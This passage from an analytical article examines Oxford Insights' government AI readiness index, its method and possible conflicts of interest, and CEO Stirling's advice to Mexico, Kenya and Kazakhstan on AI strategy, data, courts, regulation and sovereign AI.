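Levy Yeyati, Chatham House and Diallo and colleagues criticise the index's method, not the firm's motives. The known clients do not seem to have obviously benefited either. Bulgaria ranks 59th and Kenya 68th. The UK, where the firm does much of its work, ranks 3rd, but Levy Yeyati lists it among the countries that most indexes place near the top. The close match with the IMF's scores is mildly reassuring, because large favours to many clients would probably have weakened it. However, a few extra points for one country would not show up in that comparison, which also predates the 2025 method.

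A proper check would focus on the indicators that researchers score by reading government documents, because those leave the most room for judgement. It would compare clients' scores before and after each contract with those of similar countries that had bought nothing.

The firm's most useful safeguard is that anyone can download the full dataset. It also has an advisory council of six, including Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, Winston Ojenge of the African Centre for Technology Studies and Yolanda Martinez of the World Bank. Their knowledge should improve the index, but they are not independent auditors. Laurence Liew is a director at AI Singapore and Anir Chowdhury advises Bangladesh's AI programme, so two of the six have ties to programmes in countries that the index ranks. Iida and colleagues name the members but do not describe their powers. Publishing the index with a list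 of the governments that had paid the firm in the past year would do more to settle whether the ranking can be trusted.

The firm's plan to rank cities has made the issue more pressing. *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (2026), an Oxford Insights press release from early October, proposes a City AI Readiness Index based on a new study of Abu Dhabi. The release's headline and summary do not name a funder. If Abu Dhabi's government paid for the study, the firm would be designing a ranking around a customer that will presumably appear in it.

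Even with independent funding, one city is a narrow basis for a general measure. Abu Dhabi is rich and is the capital of a country that is keenly interested in AI rankings. Criteria based on its experience might suit Dubai or Singapore much better than Nairobi. Testing the criteria in several cities with different budgets would show whether this is true.

The proposal also competes with the first Intelligent Cities Index, which Boston Consulting Group (BCG), another firm that advises governments, had published a month earlier. According to *AI readiness fails to guarantee city delivery* (Andrews, 2026), BCG found that some cities with strong institutions and sophisticated AI strategies were slow to put services into use, while others made real progress from more modest foundations.

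### Whether a high score predicts better use

The most important question about Oxford Insights' index is whether governments with high scores go on to use AI better in public services. BCG's finding suggests that readiness and results don't always match, but it concerns cities and is based on different measurements. Levy Yeyati compared the index with other indexes, and Diallo and colleagues examined its sources and four countries' policies. Neither study followed governments over time to see whether the high scorers got more out of AI.

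A test of the ranking would compare scores from, say, 2022 with how public services were using AI several years later. It would have to allow for national income, since rich countries tend to have both higher scores and better services. The later measure would also have to come from outside the index. Otherwise a government's existing online services could raise its score and then count as evidence that the score was right.

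That outside measure is hard to find. The OECD examined 200 examples of AI in government, across 11 functions, and concluded that only a handful of innovations had spread far enough to transform how public institutions work. It has since asked governments for more examples because the evidence is incomplete. Examples that governments volunteer will not be enough, because a fair test also requires data on failures and on the governments that never replied.

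## What does Stirling say governments should do about AI?

Stirling advises governments to decide what they want from AI and then invest in the companies, skills and data it depends on. He is wary of regulating early, though he would probably keep AI out of the courts. He expressed most of these views in a two-part interview with The Astana Times, an English-language newspaper in Kazakhstan, in early 2025, after attending a technology conference in Almaty.

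### Strategy, companies and money

In The Astana Times' *What It Takes to Be AI Ready Government?*, Stirling described an ideal government as strong in the three areas the index then measured. It has a clear vision for AI, with suitable regulation and attention to ethical risks. It has a domestic technology sector that can work with AI. It also has digital infrastructure and usable data, because otherwise "there is nothing for the AI to run on".

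The United States came first in the 2024 edition, mainly because of its much larger technology market, but Stirling considered Singapore the most AI-ready government because of its "good balanced performance". Singapore, he said, had worked out what it wanted from AI and what guardrails to set, and its interventionist state had invested in technology companies for 20 or 30 years. It had also done the dull work of collecting and cleaning data and making it available through application programming interfaces, which let one computer system request data from another.

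His judgement departs from his own firm's arithmetic, which takes no account of balance. An index that valued it could use a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. Pillar scores of 90, 60 and 30 would then give about 54.5 instead of 60:

(90 × 60 × 30)^(1/3) ≈ 54.5

Three scores of 60 would still give 60. The United Nations Development Programme adopted this method for its Human Development Index in 2010.

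Stirling called for a domestic technology sector, but asked only for companies able to "work with AI and harness it". A local firm in a small country could do that by adapting a foreign model for a health ministry, without building its own.

Stirling put more stress on public money in 2019, when the UK had just slipped to second place in the index. He told Information Age, in *UK near top of AI index*, that France, Germany and China had announced large investments and strategies, and that the UK needed "a clear national strategy and investment programme" if it wanted to stay ahead. The UK published a national AI strategy in 2021, but there is little reason to credit him with this, because the government had announced a large AI package before his warning.

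The warning fits poorly with the report he was promoting, in which he and Hannah Miller wrote that they did not want to fuel a global race for AI. He urged the UK to act because its rivals were spending. A country may well need a strategy and an investment programme, but comparing its position with France's does little to help it decide what to spend the money on.

Stirling was more specific about Kazakhstan. He praised its planned international AI centre, a training programme run with Google, and AI Sana, an AI skills programme that aims to reach 100,000 participants in its first stage. These were all plans or recent launches, and he said time would tell how they worked out. He thought the country's good mathematics and computer science gave it a technical base, and suggested that it "shout about the successes" of people who had set up companies there if it wanted to attract others.

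### Publishing data so that models know a country

Stirling has argued for open data since his time in government, but AI gave him a new reason. If Kazakhstan published no data about itself, he told The Astana Times, no AI model would understand its history or culture. People there would still use the models because they are useful, but the answers they got would be partial or from someone else's perspective. Most people rely on a few models built in the United States or China, so he wanted countries to publish data about themselves.

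The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the kind of data matters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text. A spreadsheet of bus stops, though useful for journey planning, teaches a model almost nothing about Kazakh literature. Digitised newspapers, books, court judgments and broadcast transcripts would teach it much more, but governments often don't own the rights to them. Developers also decide what to include in training, so publishing data makes good coverage possible but doesn't guarantee it. A government that wants good coverage would need to test the leading models on its own language and history, and publish the tests.

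Stirling thought AI progress depended on more than data and computing power. He said that before Christmas 2024, people had assumed more of both would produce ever more powerful AI. The Chinese model DeepSeek then showed that there was still room for better mathematics and algorithms.

### Advice in Mexico

Oxford Insights had been giving similar advice for years. In 2017 the Mexican government decided to develop Latin America's first national AI strategy, according to Zapata and Gomez-Mont's *Mexico* (2020). Oxford Insights wrote the preparatory study, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico*, with C Minds, the organisation Constanza Gomez-Mont ran. Zapata and Gomez-Mont say the Mexican and British governments commissioned it through the UK's Prosperity Fund. Malta Business Weekly names the British Embassy in Mexico as the commissioner, probably referring to the same arrangement.

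The study reviewed AI policy in other countries, assessed Mexico's opportunities and estimated the effect of AI on Mexican jobs over 20 years. Malta Business Weekly reports that it drew on interviews with 68 experts, while Zapata and Gomez-Mont say more than 80 were consulted. The OECD's citation names only Stirling's co-founder, Emma Martinho-Truswell, followed by "et al.", so the study's recommendations are better evidence of the firm's thinking than of his own.

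The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Mexico AI Strategy* lists recommendations in five areas:

- **Government:** set up an AI steering group and design an Office for AI to carry the strategy across departments.
- **Research:** create a national AI research centre, reform intellectual property law and build a "data sandbox" where researchers and companies can share data.
- **Skills:** train civil servants, teach computational thinking in schools and expand postgraduate courses.
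- **Data:** maintain open data, update privacy law and create datasets that represent Mexico.
- **Ethics and regulation:** create an ethics council to issue guidelines and quality marks, and revise competition law to take account of the value of data.

The call for datasets that represent Mexico anticipates what Stirling told the Kazakhs seven years later.

The president's office launched its strategy in March 2018, three months before the study came out, so officials must have worked from its findings before publication. The strategy set up an AI subcommission of government, industry and academia, and promised a public consultation on the study's medium- and long-term recommendations. It also aimed to keep the work going through changes of government.

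That last aim failed almost at once. After the 2018 election the new administration had other priorities, and much of the government's digital work stopped. Cristina Martínez Pinto of C Minds told Malta Business Weekly that changes of administration were the main obstacle to creating and maintaining a strategy. IA2030Mx, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups that the study helped create, lasted longer. It grew from 10 institutions to more than 110 and surveyed over 1,500 people, but it could not run an Office for AI or fund a research centre. Mexico still had no comprehensive national strategy in 2026.

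The Wilson Center's *Mexico's Bet on Artificial Intelligence* links the lack of a strategy to Mexico's fall in the index from 22nd in 2018 to 68th. Mexico did lose momentum, but comparing these two ranks is a misleading way to show it. There was no 2018 edition, so the 22nd place almost certainly comes from the first table, which ranked only 35 countries. That rank was in the bottom half, while 68th out of more than 180 countries is well inside the top half.

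### Advice in Africa

Oxford Insights has helped to build civil servants' AI skills in Kenya, and the government there has also used the firm's index to help assess the country's readiness for AI. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030* (2025) includes a table of the country's results on the index alongside those from a UNESCO readiness assessment, although the table doesn't show that the index changed any decision.

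The firm has also given broader advice in the index's regional chapters. In its commentary on Sub-Saharan Africa, which ICTworks republished in edited form, the firm credited international organisations with helping Rwanda and Senegal write their strategies. It argued that an African Union strategy could give other countries a blueprint and save them time and money. The African Union adopted one in 2024, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which also lists Ethiopia and Zambia among that year's new national strategies and Kenya among those of 2025.

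A shared blueprint saves effort, but it can also make it easier to produce a strategy that has little to do with a country's budget or electricity supply. The Global Center on AI Governance raised a similar doubt in *African countries are racing to create AI strategies*, whose title also asks whether they are "putting the cart before the horse". Mexico's experience suggests checking whether any such strategy names a budget and an office that would survive an election.

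When the 2019 edition came out, Fernando Perini of IDRC told Information Age he worried that the gap in readiness could turn some countries into "testing grounds". Even a government with a strategy may end up trying out systems that richer countries would reject if it has no staff who can question a supplier.

### Courts, medicine and who sets the limits

In the second part of the 2025 interview, The Astana Times' *AI Reflects Society's Biases, Says Oxford Insights CEO*, Stirling said he would probably have AI in medicine but "probably wouldn't have it in court". His reason was that courts take away people's life and liberty, while medicine gives it back. He could understand why someone might object to AI in medicine too.

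This is too simple as a general rule. A missed tumour can kill a patient, and a court can set an innocent person free. Medical software can also be unfair in much the same way as court software. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

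There is a better argument for his conclusion. A hospital can often use later biopsies to check a program that reads scans. A court that jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have offended if released, so many of its mistakes stay hidden. A defendant also cannot refuse a sentence the way a patient can usually refuse treatment. These reasons apply to decisions about bail and sentencing but not to a program that transcribes hearings, so it makes more sense to judge AI by its task than by the institution that uses it.

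Stirling supported his view with a story about a model that helped American courts make decisions. He said it worked well until tests showed that it was deciding "purely" on defendants' ethnicity, a pattern it had learned from the courts' earlier decisions. He did not name the courts or the model.

COMPAS, the best-known American case, doesn't fit this description. It is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, because when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending,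 an imperfect tool generally cannot give them equal error rates and also make each score mean the same chance of reoffending.

COMPAS does not use race as an input, and it predicts reoffending instead of copying judges. If Stirling had COMPAS in mind, he was right that its results differed by race, but wrong that they were based purely on ethnicity and wrong about how the difference arose. His larger point, that such a model is "holding up a mirror to our society", is still valid because arrest records partly reflect whom the police choose to stop.

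He wanted society to discuss these uses and set the boundaries, instead of following people who are too enthusiastic or too negative about the technology. A majority may, however, accept a tool whose mistakes fall on a minority. Public debate can decide whether courts should use risk scores at all, but defendants also need a right to see and challenge their scores, even if the tool is popular.

### Regulation, ethics and procurement

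Stirling told The Astana Times that regulating "too hard and too early" could stifle an industry a country wants to grow. He said that laws are hard to change once passed, while the technology was changing from week to week. The newspaper placed this remark after a sentence on the European Union's AI Act, but he did not say in the published quotation that the Act went too far.

He also wanted governments to update their laws on privacy and fake content, and asked whether a person's image should count as personal data. The two positions are compatible, but they leave open when a government should act. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when its harms are hard to foresee, but by the time the harms are clear, people depend on it. One solution is to write laws about the harm instead of the technology. The newspaper pointed out that European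 rules on the use of people's images came long before AI-generated pictures. Those rules still apply to such pictures.

In their 2019 report, Stirling and Miller warned that using AI in public services without proper care for ethics and safety could be "at best ineffective, and at worst, very dangerous". Information Age quoted the passage.

Oxford Insights' procurement projects are better evidence of the firm's interests than of Stirling's personal views. The firm has worked on helping the National Health Service buy better medical technology, on the use of generative AI to identify risks in public contracts, and on an evaluation of the Open Contracting Partnership's programme. Buying well matters a great deal to most governments because they will buy far more AI than they build.

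### Model makers and model takers

In the 2025 index report by Iida and colleagues, "A note from our CEO" divides countries into "model makers" and "model takers". The note is almost certainly Stirling's, because he was the firm's chief executive when he spoke to The Astana Times and its only director when the corrected report came out.

Model makers are the few countries with enough money and talent to build the most advanced AI. Model takers have to manage its effects on their societies and economies. The note predicted that the distinction would become clearer in 2026. It also contrasted the American and Chinese effort to control the main AI technologies with the "quieter work" of governments asking how AI could serve their own priorities. It warned that surprises could upset such expectations, as DeepSeek had shown.

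The Austrian institute oiip takes a similar view in *The Great AI Game*. It considers complete independence in AI implausible for almost every state, because a few suppliers dominate each layer of the technology. It describes the real choice as between different forms of "managed dependency".

That phrase is more useful than "model taker", which covers very different situations. One government may rent a model from an American company. Another may download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and run it on its own computers. Both use someone else's model, but a foreign supplier can cut off only the first government's access.

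Researchers at Oxford University have gone further and questioned whether countries that rely on other countries' AI must keep doing so. They told the UK Parliament that servers in British data centres could become unusable if foreign companies or their governments restricted access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). They recommended sovereign control of the computing that critical national functions need. They also proposed that the UK, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea build advanced AI together, on the model of Airbus or the physics laboratory CERN. They accept that no middle power is likely to reach the frontier alone, but they object to the idea that each country must act by itself. The cost would be enormous, and the partners would have to agree on who controls the result.

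Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. Such a strategy need not involve building a frontier model, and is closer to what Stirling recommended in Kazakhstan.

Stirling's interest in the international side of AI dates back to at least January 2019, when ITIF listed him at an event on what AI would mean for diplomacy. Oxford Insights has written about the subject much more often in 2026, with articles including "There is no side to take on frontier AI" in July, "The case for bilateral AI safety" in September and "Pacing the frontier: the limits of voluntary restraint" on 2 October. Its home page lists these articles, and a June article on five lessons from advising governments, without naming authors, so none of them can safely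 be read as Stirling's own views.

The October title echoes Pacing the Frontier, an open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. A company that voluntarily slows down alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. The government support they requested would address this problem only if other countries joined in and could check that everyone was keeping to the agreement.
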